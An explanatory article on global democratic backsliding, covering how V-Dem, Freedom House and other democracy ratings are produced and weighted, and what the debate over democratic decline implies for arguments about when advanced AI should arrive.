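# Global Democratic Backsliding and the Timing of Advanced AI

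## What democratic backsliding means and why it enters the debate on AI timing

Democratic backsliding happens when people who hold state power weaken or remove the institutions that sustain a democracy, such as free elections, independent courts and a critical press. It became a large field of study after the mid-2000s, when the best-known global democracy ratings stopped rising; several have since fallen. Backsliding enters the debate on AI timing because some people expect AI to become powerful enough to hold political arrangements in place for a very long time. On that view, the condition of democracy when such AI arrives could matter for generations. Some of them conclude that it should arrive soon, before political conditions get worse.

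### Kinds of regime and kinds of decline

In an electoral democracy, citizens choose their rulers in free and fair multiparty elections and have the freedoms those elections need, including the freedom to speak, publish, form parties and campaign. In a liberal democracy, the courts and legislature can also check the executive, and the law protects everyone's civil liberties equally. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies countries worldwide using these categories, with Denmark as a liberal democracy and Brazil as an electoral one. The report is published yearly by V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project that turns the judgments of several thousand scholars and country experts into scores. It also distinguishes electoral autocracies, such as Russia, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, from closed autocracies,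 such as China, which hold no multiparty elections for the chief executive or legislature.

Countries can lose ground anywhere along this range. Greece has experienced backsliding but remains a democracy. It dropped out of V-Dem's liberal category almost as soon as its decline began in 2020, while, according to Nord and colleagues, the government of Kyriakos Mitsotakis weakened the rule of law and attacked media freedom. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010, but V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2018, which makes it a case of democratic breakdown. (The data stop at the end of 2025, before Hungary's election of April 2026.) Belarus was already an electoral autocracy and became a closed one.

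Autocratization means any substantial move away from democracy, so the term covers Greece, Hungary and Belarus. Backsliding covers only the first two under the definition most scholars quote, from Bermeo (2016), *On Democratic Backsliding*. Some political scientists apply "backsliding" to any regime, but Lührmann and Lindberg (2019), in *A third wave of autocratization is here*, object that an autocracy has no democracy to slide back from and that "sliding" makes a deliberate act sound accidental.

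Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argue that the literature often fails to distinguish between a decline from liberal to electoral democracy, the collapse of a democracy, and an autocracy's shift toward personal rule by one leader. The distinction matters when counting cases. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list as autocratizing in 2025, 16 were autocracies before the process began, so the total is not a count of declining democracies. Classification is also uncertain for 21 countries, which V-Dem places so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side.

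### Executive aggrandizement

Bermeo, a political scientist at Oxford, found that open-ended military coups had declined since the Cold War and become rare. Such coups are how many people picture a democracy dying. "Executive coups", in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992, had also declined, as had crude vote fraud on election day. Other methods had persisted or spread, including coups whose leaders promise a quick return to elections, manipulation of the rules long before polling day, and what she named executive aggrandizement.

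Executive aggrandizement happens when elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one by one, through legal channels. They put each change to a vote or have a freely elected official decree it, so that they can present it as the people's will. Turkey is Bermeo's main example. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won decisively in 2002 and took larger shares of the vote in 2007 and 2011. In 2010 a referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges and control the board that disciplines them. Within six months, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, which then sent the elected Congress into permanent recess and took over its work.

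Democratic backsliding is harder to see than a coup, partly because it doesn't happen on a single date. *Facing Up to the Democratic Recession* (Diamond, 2015) places the end of Russian democracy in 2000, after a fraudulent first-round victory for Vladimir Putin. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties every year, places it in 2005.

Each step also looks ordinary on its own. Established democracies often amend their electoral laws and broadcasting rules, and it is hard to prove that a particular amendment has a bad purpose. Sometimes the purpose is mixed. The Turkish reforms reduced the power of military and civilian elites who were not good democrats themselves, and Bermeo points out that each of Correa's three elected predecessors had been forced from office early, which gave him a defensive motive for curbing the press, the courts and the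 legislature.

Resistance is weaker for the same reasons. People seldom protest over district boundaries or the membership of electoral commissions, and a government can dismiss protesting judges and journalists as special interests. The government usually has majority support too, since a leader without it could not have passed the laws. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen cases and came to a similar view, that small, gradual abuses divide and disorient the opposition, especially where politics is already polarized and the ruler controls the legislature.

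Lührmann and Lindberg measured this change of method by examining every episode since 1900 in which a democracy lost at least 0.1 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. Since 1994, 70 percent of these episodes have been gradual erosions by leaders who came to power legally. The largest one-year drop in the median episode was 0.31 before 1994 and has been 0.08 since. Part of the contrast is due to foreign invasions, which account for 29 percent of the earlier episodes and tell us little about how domestic politicians behave. But the other earlier episodes were coups and sudden seizures of power by elected leaders, so the shift toward slow and legal methods would still appear if the invasions were excluded.

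Bermeo was fairly hopeful about slow backsliding because it leaves some institutions standing, and opponents can use them to win power back. Her two examples were Venezuela and Ecuador. When she was writing at the end of 2015, Venezuela's opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, and Correa had announced that he would not run again in Ecuador. Ten years later, V-Dem lists Ecuador as an electoral democracy and Venezuela as an electoral autocracy.

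### Waves, a recession, and the people who doubted it

The vocabulary of waves comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Plattner (2024), in *Getting Over the Third Wave*, restates the definition of a wave of democratization as a period in which moves to democracy significantly outnumber moves in the opposite direction. Huntington (1991), in *Democracy's Third Wave*, counted three. The first began in the 1820s, when the United States extended the vote to a large share of its men, and had produced 29 democracies by 1926. A "reverse wave", starting with Mussolini's rise in Italy, reduced the number to 12 by 1942. The Allied victory in the Second World War started the second wave, which raised the number to 36 in 1962, before a second reverse wave lowered it to 30. The third wave began in April 1974, when a revolution in Portugal ended almost five decades of dictatorship, and by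 1990 at least 30 countries had moved to democracy. Huntington wrote that no social scientist could reliably say whether this wave was early in a long run or near the end of a short one.

Democracy continued to spread for about another fifteen years. By Diamond's count, the number of democracies held steady or grew in every year from 1975 to 2007. Freedom House's average score, on a scale from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), improved from 4.38 in 1974 to 3.22 in 2005. It then slipped to about 3.30, while the number of electoral democracies fluctuated between 114 and 119.

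Diamond called this a "mild but protracted democratic recession". He conceded that the averages alone could just as well describe an equilibrium. His case rested on what lay under them: 25 breakdowns of democracy since 2000, thirteen of them the work of elected rulers abusing their power, together with harsher autocracies and a loss of confidence in the rich democracies, the United States first among them. He was not announcing a collapse. The abstract of *Facing Up to the Democratic Recession* expressly denies that a third reverse wave had begun. (Lührmann and Lindberg use "democratic recession" in another sense, for a decline inside a single democracy.)

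In the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Levitsky and Way (2015) flatly denied that democracy was in recession. *The Myth of Democratic Recession* compared four democracy indices and found that from 2005 to 2013 only Freedom House's average had fallen, from 0.63 to 0.62 on a common scale. Levitsky and Way argued that many observers saw a decline because they had misread the 1990s. When the Soviet Union fell, many dictatorships lost their money and foreign patrons and could no longer rig elections or crush rivals effectively. Observers mistook this weakness for democratization, and Freedom House even upgraded Turkmenistan to "Partly Free". When high commodity prices brought the money back in the 2000s, the same rulers tightened their grip, which made it look as though democracies were failing.

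Much of the disagreement is about which countries were democracies in the first place. Diamond's list of breakdowns includes Russia in 2000 and Turkey in 2014. Levitsky and Way could reject both cases without disputing the events themselves. They argued that Russian politics under Boris Yeltsin was competitive because the state was in disarray, and that Turkey before Erdoğan, with its powerful army and its bans on Kurdish and Islamist parties, had never been democratic. They counted only two unambiguous democracies that had collapsed and stayed authoritarian, Thailand and Venezuela.

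In 2019, Lührmann and Lindberg revived the language of waves, dating the start of a third wave of autocratization to 1994. The number of democracies was still growing then, but they define such a wave as a period in which fewer and fewer countries are democratizing while more and more are autocratizing, whichever group is larger. Skaaning (2020), in *Waves of autocratization and democratization*, objected that the usual understanding compares the size or number of declines with those of advances, and that a measure based on this comparison gives different dates. The objection seems right about the starting date. In the revised data of Nord and colleagues, autocratizing countries did not outnumber democratizing ones until 2012, so it is misleading to describe the world as in retreat since 1994.

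Others would drop the wave metaphor without dismissing the decline. Tomini (2021) advised colleagues not to think in terms of waves but insisted that autocratization deserves study, and Plattner proposed retiring Huntington's scheme even though he considers the evidence of decline overwhelming. The arguments for doubting the decline itself have changed. Levitsky and Way accepted the indices' scores and found little change in them. Little and Meng ask whether the experts behind the scores have become more pessimistic, and look for evidence that requires less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections.

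The other camp now sounds more alarmed. In 2019 Lührmann and Lindberg wrote that "panic is not warranted". *Democracy Report 2026*, which Lindberg co-wrote, describes the present wave as worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude.

### Advanced AI and lock-in

Advanced AI, which some writers call transformative AI, means AI that can do most human intellectual work and so transform the economy and the state. Lock-in means that institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. Past autocracies have been vulnerable because rulers die, heirs quarrel, and dictators need many soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. The fear is that AI able to do those people's work would remove the need for their consent, and that a regime in power at the right moment could then keep it far longer than any has before. A constitution or a moral outlook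 could also be locked in, and people who think their own generation is still wrong about important things may not want even a fairly good one made permanent.

Someone who fears lock-in may expect the governments in power when advanced AI arrives to decide how to use it, and so want it sooner, while more of those governments, or the most important ones, still answer to voters. Someone else with the same fear may want it later, because democracies might recover in the meantime and people would have longer to work out how to prevent its misuse.

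Both of these people are answering three questions at once: whether democracy has declined, whether it will go on declining, and whether either answer bears on when anyone should build advanced AI. Answering one does not settle the others. Bermeo thought that backsliding was real but reversible. Levitsky and Way saw no decline up to 2013, yet they thought that conditions for new democracies were getting worse. Both of Huntington's reverse waves ended, although the word "wave" can suggest that a past decline will continue. When to build advanced AI also depends on matters that democracy ratings don't measure, including which governments would control the technology and what else might go wrong if its builders hurried.

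## How expert ratings of democracy are produced

Whether democracy has declined depends partly on how it is measured. Most of the measures in this debate are expert-coded ratings, which are scores built from specialists' judgments about a country. V-Dem produces the most detailed ones, including its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) and Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), which both run from 0 to 1. Experts answer narrow questions, a statistical model turns their answers into estimates, and fixed formulas combine the estimates into an index. Errors in the answers can carry through to the index, depending on whether experts make them independently or share them.

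### The questionnaire

One V-Dem question asks whether a national election was free from violence by people other than the government and its agents. Experts choose among five answers, numbered 0 to 4: "No", "Not really", "Somewhat", "Almost" and "Peaceful". *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) gives the full description of each. "Not really" means significant violence in limited parts of the country, in which a few people may have died. "Somewhat" means outbreaks lasting a day or two in a small area, and "Almost" means isolated acts that killed nobody. Other questions leave more to the expert's judgment, such as whether the election as a whole was free and fair. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues class that item as particularly subjective in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), even though most of them work on V-Dem.

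V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for every question, country and year. Most are academics, and each answers only the surveys on topics they know, such as elections, courts or the media. At least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country, unless that would be dangerous or no independent person is available. V-Dem excludes people with close ties to a political party or to senior officials. The experts work alone and attach a confidence level to each rating, and V-Dem keeps their names secret. V-Dem also checked whether personal traits such as age, sex or education predict how experts rate. Only country of origin did so consistently, with experts rating their own country more harshly.

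Five raters is a small number, and some drop out. V-Dem strongly advises in its codebook notes against using scores based on three or fewer ratings, because a rater's departure can change such a score even if nothing has changed in the country.

### The measurement model

Two experts can know the same facts and still choose different answers. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) write in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly'". Averaging the answers would mix real differences between countries with differences in how experts use the answer options. V-Dem instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers.

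The model starts from the assumption that each expert perceives the true state of affairs with some random error, and then picks the answer whose range contains that perception. The probability of a given answer is

$$\Pr(y_{ctr}=k)=F(\gamma_{r,k}-\beta_r z_{ct})-F(\gamma_{r,k-1}-\beta_r z_{ct})$$

- $y_{ctr}$ is the answer that expert $r$ gives for country $c$ in period $t$, and $k$ is one of the possible answers.
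- $z_{ct}$ is the true level of the thing in question, here freedom from election violence. Nobody observes it directly. It lies on a continuous scale on which 0 is roughly the average for all countries and years.
- $\beta_r$ is the expert's reliability. It equals $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of the expert's errors.
- $\gamma_{r,k}$ is a threshold, the point at which expert $r$ moves from answer $k$ to the next one up, divided by $\sigma_r$. The bottom threshold is minus infinity and the top one plus infinity, so every perception falls under some answer.
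- $F$ gives the probability that a random error, drawn from a bell curve, falls below a certain value.

Suppose the true level is 0.5 and an expert answers "Almost" whenever she perceives a value between 0.3 and 1.3. She will choose "Almost" only 37 percent of the time if her typical error is 1, but 79 percent of the time if it is 0.25. A second expert rating the same country is just as accurate, with a typical error of 0.25, but stricter, and answers "Almost" only when he perceives a value between 0.7 and 1.7. He will choose it about 21 percent of the time and will usually answer "Somewhat" instead.

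V-Dem's statisticians observe only the experts' ratings, and they estimate everything else from how those ratings agree and disagree. An expert who consistently rates a notch lower than colleagues gets different thresholds, which offset the harshness. An expert whose ratings rise when everyone else's fall gets a low $\beta_r$ and has little influence on the result. The final estimate of $z_{ct}$ is close to an average of what the experts perceived, weighted by their reliability.

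This works well within a country, where several people rate the same years. Comparing countries is harder, because most experts rate only one. If all the experts on one country were harsh and all those on another lenient, their answers alone would not reveal it. V-Dem therefore recruits "bridge coders", at least 600 so far, who rate a second country over a long period. It also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries that require no local knowledge. Coppedge and colleagues concede that bridge coding is too sparse to solve the problem fully. The model therefore starts with the average of the experts' answers, weighted by their stated confidence, and adjusts it where the data support a change. When few experts link a country to the rest, the model makes little correction.

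Long periods without change also make it difficult to estimate how reliable the experts are. In much of northern Europe, they give the same high ratings for every year since the Second World War. Counting each year separately would make them look extremely reliable, even though they may have made only one judgment. Pemstein and colleagues therefore treat any stretch in which no expert changes an answer as one observation, which they admit is probably too cautious.

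### From answers to an index

The estimate for election violence joins others about the same election, such as vote buying and intimidation by the government, in an index of clean elections. V-Dem finds what these indicators have in common by factor analysis and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Clean elections ($C$) is one of five parts of the EDI. The others are freedom of association ($A$), freedom of expression and alternative sources of information ($X$), elected officials ($O$) and suffrage ($S$). Coppedge and colleagues combine them as follows:

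$$EDI=\tfrac12\,(O\times S\times C\times A\times X)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{O}{8}+\tfrac{S}{8}+\tfrac{C}{4}+\tfrac{A}{4}+\tfrac{X}{4}\right)$$

The first half of the formula multiplies the component scores, which suits the view that every part of democracy is necessary. If the opposition cannot run, for example, it hardly matters that all adults can vote. The second half adds the scores, which suits the view that one part can make up for another. Swiss women could not vote in national elections before 1971, but they could organise, protest and read a free press, which Italians under Mussolini could not. Coppedge and colleagues accept both arguments and give them equal weight because they have no strong reason to prefer either. Elected officials and suffrage count for less in the sum because a country can score well on them by having the right formal rules.

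The table applies the formula to a hypothetical country. In the second column, its ruler starts rigging elections but changes nothing else. In the third, the same total loss is split equally among elections, association and expression.

| | Before | Rigged elections | Same loss, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suffrage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean elections | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
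| Association | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Expression | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sum (additive half) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Product (multiplicative half) | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| **EDI** | **0.68** | **0.37** | **0.43** |

The last two columns have the same sum, but the product is a third as large when the loss is concentrated. Multiplying by a score of 0.1 removes nine-tenths of what the other components would contribute, so a single very weak component sharply lowers the whole index. In practice, countries with an EDI above about 0.5 tend to count as electoral democracies in a minimal sense, so either kind of loss would put this country below that threshold.

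The LDI adds a liberal component, $L$, which averages three indices: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive.

$$LDI=0.25\,EDI^{1.585}+0.25\,L+0.5\,EDI^{1.585}\times L$$

V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would get an LDI of exactly 0.5. This requires the EDI term to equal one third, which is 0.5 raised to the power 1.585. If the invented country has a liberal component of 0.7 throughout, its LDI falls from 0.50 to 0.30 once the ruler rigs elections. A country with a perfect liberal component and an EDI of zero would still get an LDI of 0.25.

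Other formulas for the EDI would also have been reasonable. Coppedge and colleagues tried several, including pure addition and pure multiplication, and the results correlated with the official version at 0.94 to 0.99. The choice of formula has little effect on how countries rank. It mainly changes how high the scores are on average, so a world average of, say, 0.4 has meaning only in relation to the formula used.

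Each score comes with a range. V-Dem calculates each index hundreds of times, using random draws from the plausible values of every component, so disagreement about election violence, for example, widens the range for the EDI. V-Dem's best estimate of the LDI for the United States in 2025 is 0.57, with a 68 percent probability that the value lies between 0.51 and 0.62. V-Dem treats a change over time as more than measurement error if the ranges of the two scores do not overlap.

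V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score for the United States still uses their judgments of the 2024 election, and a decline in electoral conditions between elections can show up late. V-Dem also recalculates the scores for every year whenever it releases new data, and it warns on its *Download the data* page that comparing values from different releases can mislead. Anyone measuring the trend since 2015 should therefore take both the 2015 score and the current one from the latest release.

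### When all the experts become stricter

The model's thresholds vary by expert but not by year, so the model allows some experts to be stricter than others but assumes that each expert is equally strict in every year. The scores can therefore be affected by time-varying coder bias, a shift in experts' standards or mood that changes scores without any change in the country.

If all five experts for the country whose true level was 0.5 raise the level at which they start to use "Almost" from 0.3 to 0.7, most of them will switch to "Somewhat". Nobody stands out from the group, so nobody's ratings are given less weight, and the estimate falls as if violence had increased. The range around the estimate would hardly widen, because it reflects how far the experts disagree, and they still agree. If only one of the five had changed, the other four would have outweighed that person's rating.

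V-Dem researchers Pemstein and colleagues write that the project's model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds. Knutsen and colleagues, also from V-Dem, say that the model probably could not adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time. They doubt that this has happened on a large scale, because a gloomy mood would have to affect most experts and change their answers to many separate questions, each with written descriptions to hold them to a standard. This argument seems fair for a question like election violence, where the descriptions mention deaths and days, but it is less reassuring where experts give a general verdict.

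Experts' standards also seem to depend on the period they have in mind. V-Dem asked the historians who rate the years before 1900 to continue to about 1920, so that their ratings would overlap with those of its other experts. Many of the historians gave higher scores than the other experts for the same years. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were less democratic before 1900, which gave the historians a lower standard of comparison.

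The same thing could happen with new recruits. The first experts, who started in 2012, rated every year from 1900. Their replacements at first rated only the years since 2005, so they may have compared recent years with the high point of the third wave and rated them lower than someone who had just rated the 1930s would. Since the data release of March 2020, V-Dem has also asked new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, to get them thinking about the whole century before they judge the present. It does not use these older ratings to calculate scores. New experts' ratings for years that both groups cover have since come closer to those of the original experts. For recruits who joined before 2020, V-Dem measures how far their ratings differ from the original experts' in years that both rated, and shifts the model's starting value by that amount.

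These remedies bring newcomers into line with veterans, but they would not help if both groups had come to judge recent years more strictly. V-Dem's annual quality checks would not help either, because they look for experts whose ratings jump in ways that their colleagues' do not. V-Dem has removed fewer than a dozen of its 5,000 experts for such jumps. Little and Meng suspect that experts' standards have shifted together, while Knutsen and colleagues tested for a shared shift and found little sign of it.

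### Freedom House

Freedom House arrives at its scores through discussion rather than a statistical model like V-Dem's. Its annual survey, *Freedom in the World*, scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100. The indicators cover political rights (elections, political pluralism and participation, and the functioning of government) and civil liberties (expression and belief, association, the rule of law, and personal autonomy). Freedom House gives the two groups equal weight when it classifies a country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

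*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), by Freedom House's research director, Gorokhovskaia, describes how a score changes. An analyst drafts a report on a country and proposes changes to last year's scores. Regional advisers and Freedom House staff review the draft, and they decide the final scores at an annual meeting. Each year, 150 to 170 outside analysts and advisers take part, and in 2022, 72 percent of the analysts lived outside the United States. A change must meet three conditions. First, particular events must have caused it, or a gradual process must have reached its end. Second, something must have happened, so a bill or a leader's threat is not enough. Third, there must be evidence of the effect.

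These conditions should stop an analyst from lowering a score based only on a feeling. They protect less well against a mood shared by the whole meeting, because something regrettable happens in most countries every year, and the group decides whether it was bad enough to lower the score by a point. Because scoring starts from last year's score, an old mistake can also remain until an event gives someone a reason to correct it.

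The two organisations disclose different information. Since its 2018 edition, Freedom House has printed an explanation next to each changed score, so readers can see why Nicaragua, for example, lost a point and dispute the reason. V-Dem publishes its experts' individual answers without naming the experts, which allows others to rerun its model. Gorokhovskaia admits that limited resources leave parts of Freedom House's process less transparent than they should be.

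The best-known criticism predates these changes. In 2002 the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen set out standards for measuring democracy, which Knutsen and colleagues summarise. Researchers should first define democracy and list its parts, without counting anything twice or mixing up separate things. They should then choose indicators that capture those parts. Finally, they should combine the scores by a rule that fits the concept, giving more weight to parts that matter more and multiplying where a part is indispensable. They should justify whichever rule they choose, even a simple average.

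Munck and Verkuilen found that Freedom House had no clearly specified concept of democracy, that several of its indicators were redundant, and that it added up scores without explaining why. When scores are added, anything counted twice gets double weight without anyone deciding that it should. Gorokhovskaia now defines democracy as fair and contested elections, plus courts, media and civil society that can check elected officials. But Freedom House still adds up the scores, so a country whose elections become a sham loses the points for elections and keeps all the rest, as in the additive half of V-Dem's formula.

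V-Dem meets these standards better, though its mix of adding and multiplying is a compromise between two theories and follows from neither. A measure can also meet the standards and still miss most of what people now worry about. Munck and Verkuilen praised a yes-or-no classification by Adam Przeworski and colleagues because its concept was clear and its rules matched the concept. But the classification is based only on contested elections, so a country whose leader takes over the courts and the broadcasters would still count as a democracy if its elections remained competitive.

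Despite these differences, the EDI correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's ratings of political rights. This is good evidence that both measures distinguish countries as different as Denmark and North Korea. It is much weaker evidence that they track changes over time accurately, because the gaps between countries are so large that two ratings could agree closely on them and still disagree about whether democracy worldwide had declined by a few hundredths.

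### The Economist Intelligence Unit and International IDEA

Two other ratings often appear alongside these. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) presents the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, next to the scores of Freedom House and V-Dem. The EIU's method is closer to Freedom House's than to V-Dem's. Its analysts answer 60 questions, some of them using opinion surveys, and it averages the scores for five categories into an overall score from 0 to 10. One category is political culture, which V-Dem would regard as a possible cause of democracy rather than part of it.

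International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, is closer to V-Dem. Its codebook, *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026), describes indices built in stages from individual indicators, and IDEA reports separate scores for broad areas such as rights and the rule of law instead of one number for democracy. Svend-Erik Skaaning, the political scientist who developed the method, is also a project manager at V-Dem, and many of the indicators come from V-Dem. If V-Dem's experts have become too pessimistic, IDEA's scores will have fallen too, so declines in both are not independent evidence.

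## What the ratings show since the mid-2000s, and how much depends on weighting

V-Dem's world average for liberal democracy has fallen from its peak, but the size of the fall depends on how countries are weighted. The average Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) is 10 percent below its peak if all countries count equally, 30 percent below if they are weighted by population, and more than 36 percent below if they are weighted by the size of their economies. Nord and colleagues calculate all three figures from the same country scores. Freedom House and International IDEA also report a long decline that continued in 2025, while the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) thinks it stopped that year.

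### Four averages of the same scores

A weighted average multiplies each country's score $D_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

India and the Seychelles each make up one 179th of the world average when every country counts equally, but weighting by population raises India's share to about 18 percent and reduces the Seychelles' to almost nothing.

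| Countries count by | The average describes | Peak | 2025 | Fall since peak | Back to the level of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | the average country | 0.41 (2012) | 0.37 | 10% | 1995 |
| Population | the average person | 0.39 (2003) | about 0.27 | 30% | 1978 |
| Territory | the average square mile | – | – | – | 1989 |
| GDP | the average dollar of output | 0.60 (2000) | about 0.38 | over 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

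Equal weights suit someone who wants to know whether democracy is failing in more countries than it is succeeding. Each country has its own constitution, parties and courts, so each is a separate test of democracy. Little and Meng use equal weights for most of their analysis and note that population weights are not the norm in political science.

A population-weighted average measures the level of democracy the average person lives under. Nord and colleagues prefer it because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy its rights. They do not accept that progress in the Seychelles or Timor-Leste makes up for decline in India or the United States. This is a good reason to care about the weighted average, but it is a poor guide to whether democracy is in trouble generally, because one very large country can move it a lot.

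A GDP-weighted average of democracy scores shows how much of the world's economic power democracies hold, so it can fall without any country becoming less democratic. Suppose a democracy scoring 0.8 produces 90% of the world's output and an autocracy scoring 0.1 produces the rest. The average is 0.73. If the autocracy's share grows to 30% and neither score changes, the average drops to 0.59. China's economy has grown much faster than those of the rich democracies since 2000, so some of the GDP-weighted decline comes from China's larger share of output. Population-weighted averages have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because populations are growing fastest in Africa, where most people live under autocracies.

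Territory is the hardest of the four weights to justify, since land has no political rights. The territory-weighted average has fallen because several of the ten largest countries have autocratized in the past two decades: Argentina, India, Russia, the United States and, until recently, Brazil.

People who want advanced AI to arrive before politics gets worse mainly worry about the few governments that could build or control it. GDP weights come closest to reflecting that concern, because building such systems is expensive. But a GDP-weighted average combines China's economic growth with the decline of American democracy. Growth makes an existing autocracy a stronger competitor, while democratic decline changes who would be using the technology in that country. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in this average between 2024 and 2025 to the United States.

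The years in the last column can make a fall look larger than it is. The country average lost only 0.04 after 2012, but that returned it to its 1995 level because it had risen so slowly between 1995 and 2012. "Back to 1978" also doesn't mean that the world resembles that of 1978, since V-Dem counted only 36 democracies in 1975, fewer than half as many as today.

### How much comes from India and the United States

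V-Dem has classified India as an electoral autocracy since 2017, and in 2025 it moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy. India has almost 1.5 billion people, about 18 percent of the world's population, and the United States has 343 million, about 4 percent. The best-known population-weighted figures therefore depend heavily on how V-Dem rates these two countries.

Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide whose country it rates Free has dropped from 46 to 21 percent in twenty years. This drop depends on weighting countries by population. The number of countries rated Free barely changed, from 87 in 2005 to 88 now, but the countries that lost the rating had far more inhabitants than those that gained it. India, for example, went from Free to Partly Free in the 2021 edition.

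The table shows roughly how much of each change comes from the two countries.

| | Total change | India | United States | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in autocracies (V-Dem), 50% to 74% since 2005 | +24 points | +18 | 0 | +6 |
| People in liberal democracies (V-Dem), 17% to 7% since 2005 | −10 points | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| People in autocratizing countries (V-Dem), 9% to 41% since 2005 | +32 points | +18 | +4 | +10 |
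| People in Free countries (Freedom House), 46% to 21% in two decades | −25 points | −18 | 0 | −7 |
| Population-weighted LDI, 0.39 to 0.27 since 2003 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

India accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in the share of people living under autocracy. If V-Dem still classified India as a democracy, the autocratic share would be about 56 percent instead of 74. Indonesia and Mexico, which V-Dem places just on the autocratic side of the line, are large enough to account for most of the remaining six points of the increase. The American reclassification does not affect the share, because V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy.

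The last row multiplies each country's fall in the LDI by its share of world population. India's score fell by 0.309 after 2008, and with 18 percent of the world's population, that lowered the weighted average by 0.056. The American score fell by 0.218 after 2023, and with 4 percent of the population, that lowered it by 0.009. If both countries had kept their earlier scores, the population-weighted average would be about 13 percent below its peak instead of 30. The 13 percent figure is approximate, because the starting years differ and populations have changed, but it is close to the 10 percent fall in the country average. So India and the United States, mainly India, account for most of the gap between the two averages.

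None of this means the decline is not real. If Indian journalists and opposition politicians have lost freedoms, as Nord and colleagues describe, that affects more people than live in all of Europe and North America. V-Dem scores India clearly below the line between democracy and autocracy, and Freedom House reached a similar view by a different method. But a claim about "the average global citizen" that depends this much on India also depends on the small group of experts who rate India. Surprisingly, Nord and colleagues put the population-weighted average for South and Central Asia back at its level in 1976, during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. India has by far the most weight in this average, but Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan also affect it, so it is not a direct comparison of India then and now.

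Little and Meng tested how much the largest countries affect the results, using data up to about 2020. They compared two expert-coded ratings, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) and Freedom House's scores, with their own index, built mostly from countable facts such as election results and term limits. With equal weights, the two ratings had fallen modestly since 2000, while their own index had generally continued to rise. With population weights, both ratings looked worse over the last decade of the data, and their own index also fell noticeably from about 2018. When they left out India and China, the two ratings fell somewhat less, and their own index looked much as it did with equal weights.

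They conclude that population-weighted trends are highly sensitive to how researchers code the largest countries. That seems right, and it also applies to their own index, which can jump when a single Indian election changes which party is in power or the size of its majority. But the expert ratings still declined when the two very large countries were left out. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a little under half of the fall in the population-weighted LDI comes from countries other than India and the United States.

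### Regime counts and thresholds

At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. Twenty-one of these countries were too close to the line to classify with confidence. V-Dem counted 13 of them as democracies and eight as autocracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. V-Dem's count peaked at 95 in 2016, and the fall since then is small enough that classification errors could explain it.

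Many democracies have become less liberal and many autocracies harsher, but the total number of democracies has changed little. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, while the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35.

Categories like these make gradual changes look sudden. India's score began to fall after 2008, but V-Dem moved its entire population from the democratic total to the autocratic one in 2017. V-Dem also marks the United States as a borderline case that might still belong among the liberal democracies. If it does, 11 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, not 7 percent.

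In a commentary printed in Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, stand behind the data but find some of the report's conclusions about the global decline "overstated and lacking in nuance". They call the lines between regime types arbitrary because two countries in the same category may be quite different and two in different categories nearly alike. They also warn that India or the United States may be driving much of the population-weighted trend, and they prefer to weight countries equally.

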